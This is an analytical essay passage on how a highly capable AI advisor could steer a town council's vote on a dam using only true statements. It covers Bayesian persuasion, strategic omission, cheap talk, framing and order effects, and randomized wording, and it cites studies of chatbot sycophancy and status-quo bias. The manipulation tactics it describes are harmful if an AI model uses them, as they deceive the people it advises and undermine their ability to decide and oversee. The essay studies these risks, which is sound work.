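Half of all seeping dams are faulty, so a council that knows only about the seepage is correct to believe there is a 50 percent chance that its dam is faulty. The council ends up at 50 percent six times in ten and at zero four times in ten, which averages out to the 30 percent it started with. The advisor therefore hasn't tricked the council into overestimating the danger.

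Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, guarantees this average for anyone who reasons correctly about a source they understand. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it guarantees nothing else. The advisor can't change the council's average belief, but it can choose how the possible beliefs are spread around that average, and the vote depends only on whether the council's belief ends up above or below 50 percent. Alarming news wins the advisor the vote, while reassuring news does it no harm, since the council was going to repair the dam anyway. The advisor therefore does best by raising the alarm as often as the council will still believe it.

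The council loses by getting the seepage test instead of the scan, which would have made it right every time. Without any test, it repairs the dam and is right in 700 towns out of 1,000. With the seepage test, it is right in the 400 towns where the dam doesn't seep and in half of the other 600, again a total of 700. The council has heard something true and relevant, and often changed its vote because of it, but it decides no better than if it had never asked. Its complaint is therefore about the test it didn't get. A law that forced the advisor to publish all its results would not help, because the example already assumes such a law.

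A human prosecutor would struggle to do this well. If the judge's threshold were 51 percent instead of 50, the equivalent of the seepage test would win him no convictions. A prosecutor who doesn't know the threshold has to leave a margin, and if he aims to make the judge 60 percent sure of guilt, he can win a conviction at most half the time. An advisor that can predict the council's votes doesn't need that margin.

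However, greater intelligence won't get the advisor past 60 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who commits to a test in advance does at least as well as one who communicates in any other way, so 60 percent is an upper bound on what communication can achieve. This is one of the few limits that apply to a superior advisor however intelligent it is. But the limit holds only if the council reasons correctly and understands how the advisor selects what to report. If the council wrongly believed that only faulty dams seep, the same seepage reports would make it certain of a fault in 300 towns where there was none.

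### Reading silence as bad news

The advisor in the example chooses a test before it knows the result. A superintelligence may well know both results already. It could still commit to reporting only seepage, much as a school that knows every pupil's exact marks publishes only letter grades. But if the council knows that the advisor has seen the scan and is free to mention it, the council can draw a conclusion from its silence. An advisor that wanted removal would have every reason to report a scan showing a fault, so if it mentions only seepage, the scan was presumably clean.

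*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) works this idea out with boxes of apples. A seller may say as little as he likes about a box but may not lie, and buyers can see that it holds at most 100 apples. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because if it held three apples he could have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because if there were seven he would have said seven. Buyers therefore assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, so the seller does best to state the exact number.

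The same argument works for a market of firms, as in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018). The firm with the best news discloses it. Silence then implies less than the best news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and so on until every firm has disclosed. Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom's *Good news and bad news* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman whose buyers expect that anything he withholds is unfavorable to his product.

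If this worked for the council, the advisor would gain nothing by omitting things. The council could know nothing about dams, as long as it was suspicious enough. But Grossman's buyers also know that the seller has counted the apples, that he wants a high price, and what sort of fact he might be hiding.

Suppose first that the council isn't sure what the advisor knows. It knows that the advisor wants repair this time, but thinks there is only an even chance that the advisor has seen a scan. In 1,000 such towns, 700 dams are sound and 300 are faulty. An advisor that has seen a clean scan reports it, so 350 of the councils with sound dams hear about it. The other 350 hear nothing because their advisors have nothing to report, and all 300 councils with faulty dams hear nothing either. A council that hears nothing therefore puts the chance of a fault at 300 in 650, or 46 percent, and votes for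 repair. In 150 of those towns, the advisor had seen the fault and hidden it, even though the council reasoned correctly. The economists Robert Verrecchia and Ronald Dye showed in the 1980s that senders can reveal good news and hide bad.

A far superior advisor can't plausibly claim ignorance about a scan, which helps the council. The council is more likely to struggle with the third thing the buyers know. Anyone can picture a missing apple, but a councillor who has never heard of the chemical reaction that slowly swells old concrete won't notice that the answer leaves it out. Assuming that the advisor is always hiding something terrible wouldn't help her decide, because she would have to assume it about every dam and every alternative.

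Not knowing what the advisor wants is just as damaging. Suppose that every advisor has seen the scan, but half want removal and half want repair, and no council knows which kind it has. Advisors that want removal keep quiet about sound dams, and those that want repair keep quiet about faulty ones. In 1,000 towns, advisors keep quiet about 350 sound dams and 150 faulty ones. A council that hears nothing therefore still puts the chance of a fault at 30 percent, as it did before it asked. It repairs the dam, even in the 150 towns where the advisor kept quiet because it knew of a fault.

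Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. A sender who doesn't know what the audience wants may be safest staying silent, which is the case named in the title of the CLS Blue Sky Blog article. But an advisor that can predict votes will seldom be that uncertain.

Suspicion helps the council only if the advisor is steering it toward a particular outcome. If the advisor has no preference about the dam and left out the scan to keep its answer short, the council can't infer what the scan found from the omission. A council that assumes the worst would then form a false belief. Oddly, it would do better with an advisor it knew had bad aims than with one that might or might not have any.

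### Vague answers

So far the council has been sure that the advisor doesn't lie, but that confidence may not be justified if the council can't check what the advisor says. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this case, called cheap talk, in 1982. In cheap talk, the speaker can send messages without expense or penalty, and the listener can't verify them.

In their model, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, while the sender wants an action higher by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they want. In the town's case, the number is how far the council needs to lower the water behind the dam to make it safe, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The council wants to lower it by exactly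 that much. The advisor cares a little more about the houses downstream and wants to lower it by 5 percentage points more, so *b* is 0.05. The council knows the advisor has this bias.

The advisor can't state the right figure and expect the council to act on it. If the council took its figures at face value, the advisor would add 5 points to each. The council would learn to subtract 5, so the advisor would add 10, and no exact figure would keep its meaning. The council can still believe rougher statements, because exaggerating would mean naming the next category up, which would lead the council to a higher figure than the advisor wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender can divide the range into at most *N* intervals, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. At a bias of 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the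 advisor has at most three distinguishable messages. Each interval is wider than the one below it by 4*b*, here 20 points.

| How far the water needs to fall | What the advisor can credibly say | What the council then does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13 percent | "A little" | Lowers it 7 percent |
| 13 to 47 percent | "A fair amount" | Lowers it 30 percent |
| 47 to 100 percent | "A lot" | Lowers it 73 percent |

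The boundaries fall where the advisor has nothing to gain by moving up or down a category. If the right figure is 13.3 percent, the advisor would like 18.3, and the responses of 7 and 30 percent miss that by the same distance. With a larger bias there are fewer messages, and from 0.25 upward the council can learn nothing. Everything in the middle column is true, yet the council may lower the water by 73 percent when 50 would have been enough. Because the council can't check the figure, the advisor's answers stay vague, and both do worse on average than they would if the council knew it exactly.

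In this model, closer preferences between the two sides therefore allow more precise advice. But Kamenica and Gentzkow find that when the sender can commit to a test in advance, closer preferences can reduce how much the sender reveals.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave like Crawford and Sobel's sender. They told each of eight models the true number, its bias and how it would be scored, then had it send a short message. The biases ranged from 0.01, where the theory allows up to seven distinct messages, to 0.12, where it allows two. They collected 39,569 responses, including those from a check with no bias.

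The models typically reported the true number plus their bias rather than becoming vague. At the smallest bias, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0, where a message reveals nothing, to 1, where it reveals everything, the models scored between 0.82 and 0.96 on average, depending on the bias, whereas the theory allows only 0.18 to 0.53. These averages exclude one model that too often ignored the required format. Asking the models to maximize their own score, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference.

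Neither honesty nor simplicity quite explains why the models didn't play the game. When the researchers told them how many intervals the theory allows, the four models built for step-by-step reasoning stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, while the other four almost never did. Vagueness also wouldn't have improved their scores, because the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages and so learned to subtract the bias. In 29 of 32 comparisons, a model scored worse after getting the hint. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness improved their scores.

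An advisor that reports the true number plus a bias of 5 points is not being especially honest. A council that knows about the bias can subtract it and recover the true number, but if it trusts the figure, it will do exactly what the advisor wanted.

### Telling everything

If omissions are the problem, the advisor could leave nothing out, but telling everything can take a lot of time and effort. Unraveling, if it worked, would also end in full disclosure, with the seller stating the exact number of apples. Grossman assumes that disclosure takes almost no effort, but he gives an example where it takes a great deal. To explain his contributions to the study of ulcers in detail, a doctor might have to take the patient through four years of medical school. He could quickly say instead that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody can verify that because nobody can say what "best"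 means.

Suppose the advisor hands over 40,000 pages on the dam. If the nine councillors divide them equally and each reads 100 pages a week, they will need most of a year, and each will then have read one ninth of the answer. They will want a summary long before that. Whoever writes it has to decide whether the chemical reaction in the concrete gets a paragraph, a line or nothing. If the council asks the advisor to write the summary, the advisor is still choosing what the council reads.

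More information can also make decisions worse. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) studies people who classify cases, such as deciding whether an email is legitimate or fraudulent, with or without supporting information such as a machine's prediction. It defines the value of that information for a given case as the expected drop in errors when people see it. The value can be negative, since the information may confuse people or lead them to rely on a source that is wrong. The best policy is to show the information only where its value is positive, and only in the most valuable cases if there is a limit on how often one can show it. On benchmark datasets, a system that learned to estimate this value led to better decisions than always or never showing the information.

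This is decent evidence against always telling everything, though it is easier to over-rely on a machine's guess about an email than on a fact about a dam. But it doesn't give the council a neutral way to select facts. To learn when information helps, the system of Giacchetta and colleagues needs a record of which decisions were mistakes, which is possible for emails because each one is either fraudulent or not. For the dam, somebody would have to decide which vote counts as a mistake. If the advisor decides, then selecting the most helpful facts means selecting the ones that produce the vote it considers right.

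In two user studies, the learned policy did as well as or better than letting people choose for themselves when to see the information, depending on the task. Its advantage may have been reduced because people seemed to follow information less when it arrived automatically than when they had asked for it. This weaker influence is a drawback when people are classifying emails, but it might be an advantage for a council worried about steering, since the facts the council asks for reflect its own sense of what matters, even if that sense is poor.

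Publishing the 40,000 pages with the summary is still better than publishing the summary alone, because the farmers could hire an engineer or ask a rival advisor to look for what the summary omits. But an omission could go unnoticed, or be found only after the vote.

### Selecting what the asker wants to hear

Today's chatbots already select among truths, and the best-studied pattern is sycophancy, the tendency to support what users already think. A sycophantic chatbot can have a large effect on what users believe even if it has no preference about what they decide.

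*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly. She wants to know, for example, whether vaccines are safe, and starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that they are. In each of 100 rounds, she says either that they are safe or that they aren't, choosing at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot then sees two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth, and reports one of them accurately. In some rounds it picks at random, and in the others it picks the one that best supports what she has just said.

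When she voices the false view, an impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it 40 percent of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two items points the wrong way, which is 64 percent of the time. She then becomes more likely to voice the false view in the next round, which gives the chatbot another chance to support it. Chandra and colleagues counted how often she ended up at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood. This happened clearly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only a tenth of the rounds.

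The chatbot in the study had only two facts to choose from each time. With ten facts of the same quality, at least one would support the wrong conclusion 99.4 percent of the time. An advisor that knows far more than ten facts about a dam will almost always have a true one to support whichever conclusion it promotes.

A warned user knows that the chatbot may be selecting what it tells her and tries to work out how often it does. Warned users were misled much less than unwarned ones, but still more than users of an impartial chatbot once at least a fifth of the rounds were sycophantic. A chatbot restricted to true facts misled warned users more often than one that could make facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect than invention. The averaging rule still gives a warned user some protection. If her picture of how the chatbot might behave is accurate, she should be wrong in only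 about one in a hundred of the cases where she is 99 percent sure. An unwarned user has no such protection, because she interprets the evidence as if nobody had selected it.

Real people fared better than this suggests in the largest experiment so far on sycophancy and actual choices. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decision tasks each from a set of thirty, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o and usually replied in about two sentences.

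The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favored the user's leaning. Even so, the choices of users who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent predicted that these users would move further apart, as they would have if they had simply followed the balance of arguments. The chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

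This is probably because 38 percent of the chatbot's arguments still went against the user's leaning. A person who leans toward investing has probably thought of the reasons to invest, so one reason not to may tell her more than three she already had. The slant still mattered. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to make users feel confident about their leaning, the gap grew from 29 points to 59 and users' choices almost stopped converging, though they didn't move apart.

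This is good news about chatbots, and it suggests that a slanted but informative advisor can be better than none, but we can learn much less from it about the dam. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the distance between people who leaned in opposite directions. A chatbot that pushed all of them equally far toward the same choice would have left that distance unchanged, and the council has to fear that kind of push. The chatbot also slanted its arguments toward whatever each user already favored, not toward an outcome of its own. An advisor trying to get the dam removed could leave out the arguments that a councillor leaning toward removal hadn't thought of, which are the kind that did the most good in this study.

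In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) did look at whether advice moved people's choices in one direction. Their final sample was 572 people, some of whom served as advisors. The rest decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, to another participant or to nobody. They gave the charity an average of £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant.

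That doesn't quite prove that advice had no effect. People who talked to the AI gave £4.60 less than people who talked to nobody, and the data are only about 2.4 times as likely if there is no real effect as if there is one. For the other comparisons, this ratio is between 5 and 6, which is at most moderate evidence of no effect.

The conversations suggest why the effect was small. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. But when it suggested an amount to participants, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. It also affirmed what participants were doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors. The model didn't press its own answer on anyone, and because it mostly went along with people, the experiment can't show how far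 they would move if it went along with them less.

Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisors. They also rated an advisor, human or AI, as less manipulative the more it seemed to agree with them. A council that relied on its own sense of being manipulated would therefore tend to be less wary of an advisor that told each member what she wanted to hear. Such an advisor wouldn't need to shift the average opinion in the town at all. With four votes fixed on each side, it could decide the outcome by telling the ninth councillor one true fact that matters to her and leaving out another that would have changed her mind back.

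## Wording and order: the same facts told in different ways

An advisor that left out nothing important about the dam would still have to choose how to word each fact and what order to put the facts in. With only four facts and two ways of wording each, it could choose among 384 answers that all describe the dam equally fully. Psychologists call alternative wordings of the same fact frames. People often choose differently depending on which frame they hear, even when they could easily translate one into the other.

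### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. A group of 152 students chose between two programs. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first program.

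Another 155 students chose between the same two programs, but read about deaths instead of lives saved. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time only 22 percent chose the sure program.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, which the wording sets, and that each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the sure program looks better. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, losing 400 people for certain counts as minus 20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 counts as minus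 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

The students answered short classroom questionnaires about an imaginary disease, but Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They also describe a study by Eraker and Sox, who asked several hundred people at clinics which drug treatment they would choose for chest pain, high blood pressure or bad headaches. Most avoided risk when the descriptions were positive, such as increased life expectancy, and took risks when they were negative, such as reduced life expectancy. Patients who had the ailment did not differ significantly from those who didn't, so living with a danger may not make the householders below the dam harder to sway.

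According to Tversky and Kahneman, people normally don't notice other frames and would want their preferences not to depend on the frame. But people who discover they have chosen inconsistently often don't know which choice to give up. In the disease problem, nothing makes "200 lives saved" a truer description than "400 lives lost", or the reverse.

### How well the effect has held up

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues reran the disease problem with 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). The effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in 86 percent of the samples, and it hardly varied between American and foreign samples or between laboratories and the internet. But it was about half as large as the original, at 0.60 standard deviations against 1.13. That is a gap of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points between the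 two wordings, instead of 50.

Even half the original effect is enough to change the likely outcome of a small council's vote. If nine councillors vote independently and a change in wording raises each one's chance of voting for removal from 36 to 64 percent, the chance of a majority for removal rises from 19 to 81 percent.

The psychologist David Mandel suggested that the effect comes from loose language, since people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and found that the effect persists when the wording is precise.

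*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports a more worrying failure to reproduce the effect. In the fall of 2020, Gaines asked 1,000 Americans to imagine running their state's pandemic policy and to choose between two ways of loosening restrictions, with the same numbers as in the original problem. The sure option was only about 5 percentage points more popular when he described it by lives saved rather than deaths, a gap that could easily be due to chance. One possible explanation is that framing works on strange puzzles but fades when people have thought hard about a subject. If so, wording would have less effect on a council that has argued about its dam for years.

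The rest of the evidence doesn't support that. Most of the eleven other estimates Gaines collected from 2020 were at least as large as the one Klein and colleagues found, though none matched the original. In his own survey, the gap was larger, at about 20 points, among people who knew someone who had died of COVID, but there were too few of them to be sure. He also relays Kahneman's recollection that Tversky got the same result from public-health officials, who fell into an embarrassed silence when told they had been inconsistent. The effect seems real, though its size is uncertain, and neither expertise nor a personal stake seems likely to remove it.

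Chatbots already reframe what they pass on without being asked. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summaries were worded more positively.

### What comes first

An advisor that has settled on its wording must still decide what to say first. The best field evidence that order matters comes from ballots. California lists candidates by a randomly drawn alphabet and rotates the names between districts, so chance alone determines who is listed first where. The political scientists Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai used this to study the state's elections from 1978 to 2002. Major-party candidates gained nothing detectable from being listed first in general elections, but typically gained one to three percentage points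 in primaries. In nonpartisan races, the gain was about three points.

The pattern makes sense if order matters most to voters who have little other information. In a general election, most people can follow the party label. A councillor voting on a dam will know far more about it than a voter knows about the candidates for a minor office, so changing only the order may influence her less. But three points are enough to decide many elections, and order may matter more in an answer than on a ballot, which lists only names, because what comes first in an answer can change how people understand what comes next.

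Klein and colleagues tested an order effect of this second kind, first reported in 1950. In the original study, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if they had just said whether communist countries should let American reporters in. Presumably, they felt bound to grant the other side a right they had just claimed for their own. Klein and colleagues asked about North Korea instead and found the effect again, about half as strong as the one in the disease problem. It was significant in only 36 percent of the individual samples, so a single small sample might not show it.

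An advisor could do something similar with true and relevant material. Suppose the next town upstream has a dam with the same 4 percent chance of a hidden fault. If the answer begins with that dam, councillors will think about it as people who live below it, and many will want it gone, which will make it harder for them to keep their own. If the answer begins with their own dam, they may want to keep both. No councillor could complain that the advisor had hidden or distorted anything.

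### What a choice of wording gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that reacting to a frame is often not a mistake, because the speaker's choice of words is itself evidence. Someone who calls a cup half empty has probably seen it fuller. "Half full" would be equally true, so the listener learns about the cup's past from the speaker's choice between the two descriptions.

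They argue that if a speaker is more likely to use wording A when some background fact holds than when it doesn't, hearing A should make a listener think that fact more likely than hearing B would. Suppose the council's human engineer says "a 4 percent chance of a fault" about 80 percent of the time when a dam is worse than most, but only 30 percent of the time when it is better than most. The rest of the time he says "a 96 percent chance that it's sound". A councillor who starts out thinking the dam is equally likely to be better or worse than most should put the chance that it is worse at 73 percent if she hears the first wording, and at 22 percent if she hears the second. Her vote may reasonably change with the wording, even though both wordings state the same fact.

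Sher and McKenzie call two frames information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the choice between them. Responding differently to such frames is irrational, but responding differently to frames that are only logically equivalent may not be. In their later chapter *Framing effects and rationality*, they say there is strong evidence that the choice of frame conveys relevant information when the frames describe a single proportion, as with a treatment's survival and death rates or beef labeled 75 percent lean or 25 percent fat. People tend to name the part that is larger than they would have expected, so "25 percent fat" suggests fatty beef. They find it less clear how much this explains framing effects in risky choices like the disease problem.

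The range of answers on offer has a similar effect. Klein and colleagues reran an experiment on how much television people watch. Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours a day when that was the highest option than when it was near the low end, apparently because they assumed the middle of the range was normal. A council that hears about lowering the water by 5, 10 or 15 percent will likewise take 10 as moderate, which may be a sensible inference if an honest engineer drew up the list.

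This weakens the charge that framing bypasses people's reason. A councillor who hears "a 4 percent chance of a fault" and concludes that her engineer is worried has reasoned well. But it doesn't excuse an advisor that picks its wording to sway the vote. Such an advisor says "fault" because that word will get the dam removed, whether or not this dam is worse than most. The councillor draws the same conclusion she would from an honest speaker, but this time it has no basis. On philosophers' accounts of manipulation, this looks more like trickery than bypassing reason, and it works best on people who listen carefully.

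If an advisor always used the same wording, and told the council so, the council could infer nothing from its choice of words. If votes still depended on the wording, as they might in a case like the disease problem, the earlier charge of steering would apply to that remaining effect. A known rule would also remove a hint the council could have used. The advisor could state the hint directly, by saying that the chance of a fault is 4 percent, twice the usual figure. But somebody would then have to decide what counts as usual, because the dam may look bad compared with all dams but good compared with dams of its age.

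### Looking for a neutral wording

The advisor could use the customary wording. If engineers always report the chance of a fault, it can say "4 percent" and point to the custom, much as a doctor can point to the hospital's standard sheet. The council can look the custom up, and the advisor can't adjust it for the occasion. But a custom may have been chosen to influence people. Tversky and Kahneman, citing Thaler, note that the credit-card industry asked shops to call the difference between their cash and card prices a cash discount, not a card surcharge, because people mind losing money more than they mind missing a saving. An advisor that adopted that custom would steer people as the industry intended. Customs also differ between professions. An engineer might report a 4 percent chance of a fault and an insurer an expected loss of six houses, and the advisor would have to decide whose custom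 to follow. On a question nobody has asked before, there may be no custom.

A more direct way to take the choice away from the advisor is to have it follow the asker's wording. If the council asks how likely the dam is to be faulty, the answer is 4 percent, and if it asks how likely the dam is to be sound, the answer is 96 percent. The advisor then adds no slant of its own, but the clerk or committee chair who writes the council's question might, and that person's phrasing can matter a great deal. In a 1941 survey described by Klein and colleagues, 62 percent of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent said it should forbid them. The replication found an even larger difference. The rule also doesn't help with an open question like "What ought we to know?", which contains neither "faulty" nor "sound". And a council that has consulted the advisor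 for years will have picked up many of its phrases from the advisor's earlier answers.

An advisor that gives a bare number, which looks more neutral than words, still has to choose between the chance of a fault (0.04) and the chance of no fault (0.96). It can also describe the same reduction in risk in different ways. Suppose the 4 percent comes from two possible faults, one in the foundation and one in the spillway, at 2 percent each, and a cheap repair would fix only the foundation. The advisor can say that the repair cuts the risk from 4 percent to 2, or that it removes the risk of a faulty foundation entirely. In an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, which Tversky and Kahneman cite, people found a vaccine more attractive when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains than when they read that it worked in half of all cases.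 In both descriptions, the vaccine reduced the chance of disease from 20 percent to 10.

The remaining option is to give both wordings together, saying that there is a 4 percent chance that the dam has a hidden fault and a 96 percent chance that it doesn't. In *Evaluating framing effects*, Druckman (2001) gave people the disease problem in the survival wording, the mortality wording or both. He proposed using the choices of people who saw both as a baseline for preferences unaffected by a particular frame.

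If that were right, we would expect people who see both wordings to land between the other two groups. In Gaines's survey, they instead chose the sure option more often than people who saw only lives saved and more often than people who saw only deaths, and both differences were statistically significant. This is one survey, and an odd one, since it barely found the usual effect. Still, it suggests that a double wording may act as a third frame instead of canceling the first two. Gaines's double wording also mentioned deaths first for the sure option and lives saved first for the gamble. That order seems likely to favor the gamble, but the sure option still did better.

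Giving both wordings is probably still the best of these options for a single important figure, because it at least shows the council that there are two ways of looking at it. It is impractical for a whole answer, because giving both wordings for every fact would make the answer much longer. If the advisor did this only for the important facts, it would be deciding which facts are important.

Still, some frames are better than others. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices to make at the same time. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those options give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 percent chance of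 winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, so the odds are the same and both outcomes are $10 better. When another 86 people saw each pair already combined, all of them chose the better one.

A council that votes on its dam in March and its flood insurance in June could make the same mistake. An advisor that presented the two decisions together would influence the votes, but hardly anybody would object, because no councillor who saw the totals would want to go back to deciding separately. That gives the council a standard for some wordings, which is to prefer the one people would still want to base their decision on after seeing the alternatives. The standard doesn't settle how to describe the fault in the dam, because a councillor who compares "4 percent faulty" with "96 percent sound" will find no mistake in either.

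For such cases, Tversky and Kahneman also suggest asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?" and picking the frame that best matches how the outcome will feel. A superior advisor might be good at predicting this. But Tversky and Kahneman add that the frame can itself change how an outcome feels. A farmer who thinks he gave up water to keep his neighbors safe may mind the loss less than one who thinks the town took it from him. The advisor would then be choosing a description partly by the feelings it will create.

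### When the asker supplies the frame

The way people phrase a question also affects the answer they get. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026). They wrote 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and policy, and put each to at least six language models.

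For the controlled part of ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the researchers wrote 24 policy scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality, each involving harm to the climate. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent in one-point steps and asked every question twice, once about a new plan and once about a plan already in place. Six chatbots each answered all 4,800 versions. A separate AI model sorted the 28,800 answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

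In one pair, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 percent. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. Across all the scenarios, the chatbots favored the plan about 70 percent of the time if it already existed and about 34 percent if it was new. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2 percent of the variation, so they seem to share this bias. Two newer models from 2026 behaved the same way, although the researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

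Some coverage made the effect sound larger than it is. In *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, DeWeerdt (2026) wrote that the models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course than changing. But 7.5 is an odds ratio, and the rate itself roughly doubled. The two averages would give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the published figure presumably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios.

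Sher and McKenzie's point applies to chatbots too. The fact that a policy is already in place may be relevant, because somebody once weighed the policy and repealing it takes effort. A careful human advisor might also demand more before recommending a change. But a doubling that holds on average across every size of trade-off, from 1 percent to 100, looks harder to defend.

Models also react to changes that carry no information. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers to moral dilemmas could depend on whether the options were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports a study in which models leaned toward "no", so rephrasing a question without changing its meaning could change the advice. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental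 attitudes in language models, found that answers also shifted toward whatever ideology the user had stated.

In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. That is sensible with today's systems, as long as the person asking has noticed which option their question presents as normal. Keeping the dam could count as the status quo because the dam is there now, but so could removing it if last year's budget already included money for removal. The clerk can then truthfully ask "Should we go ahead with the removal we budgeted for?" or "Should we tear down the dam that forty farms depend on?"

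A far superior advisor would presumably not be misled by either version. It would recognize the slant in the question and know how the council would vote if the advisor answered in the clerk's terms. It could accept those terms and let the clerk steer the council, or reword the question and steer the council itself.

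## Randomized framing

The town could let chance, rather than the clerk or the advisor, decide the wording. The advisor would prepare several admissible answers about the dam, and a lottery would pick the wording and order that the council hears. If the council then heard about the fault before the farms, nobody would have chosen that order.

Ivanković and Moles trace the case for this to the political theorist Martin Wilkinson, who wrote that in a randomized setting no person is "under anyone else's control". In a post on a London School of Economics blog, Wilkinson explains that manipulation requires someone who wants to control another person's beliefs or actions in an underhand way, so the same technique can manipulate people in one case and not in another. For example, a government that enrolls workers in a pension by default isn't manipulating them if it accepts that some have good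 reasons to leave and wants those people to opt out, but a government that plans to regulate if the nudge fails is clearly trying to change what people do. On this view, a wording chosen by lottery can't manipulate the council, even if the advisor would have been manipulating it by choosing the same wording to win the vote.

### How ballots do it

California already uses a lottery of this kind to order the names on its ballots. The state's elections code, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 13112*, schedules the drawing for the 82nd day before a November general election. In 2026 that was August 13, when the California Secretary of State (2026) drew the letters of the alphabet and published the result with a recording. The San Joaquin County Registrar of Voters, in *SJC Registrar of Voters to Conduct Randomized Alphabet Drawing* (2026), invited anyone interested to watch the county's own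 drawing, held at the same time.

The new alphabet applies to every letter of a name. Kings County Elections Department's *Random Alphabet Drawing* (2026) gives the example of two candidates called Campbell and Carlson, whose order depends on whether M or R is drawn first. In the state's drawing for the June primary, M came sixth and R tenth, so Campbell would have come before Carlson. In the August drawing, R came eighteenth and M twenty-fourth, so Carlson would have come first.

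A single draw would still put the same candidate at the top everywhere, so officials also rotate the names for statewide offices. The City of Agoura Hills explains that the candidate at the top in the first of California's 80 Assembly districts moves to the bottom in the second, while everyone else moves up one place, and the same shift repeats in each district after that. With four candidates, each would come first in 20 districts, and the draw would only affect which 20.

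Some races, including those for city councils, school boards and the state legislature, use a draw but don't rotate the order. Kings County lies entirely in one Assembly district, so all its voters see the same order even in the race for governor.

Ballots are unusually well suited to having their order set by lottery. Candidates supply their own names and can hardly change them to match the letters drawn. Every order is equally accurate and about equally easy to read, and the officials who hold the drawing don't write the names they put in order. An advisor's answer about a dam has none of these advantages unless the town arranges for them.

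### What the draw leaves in place

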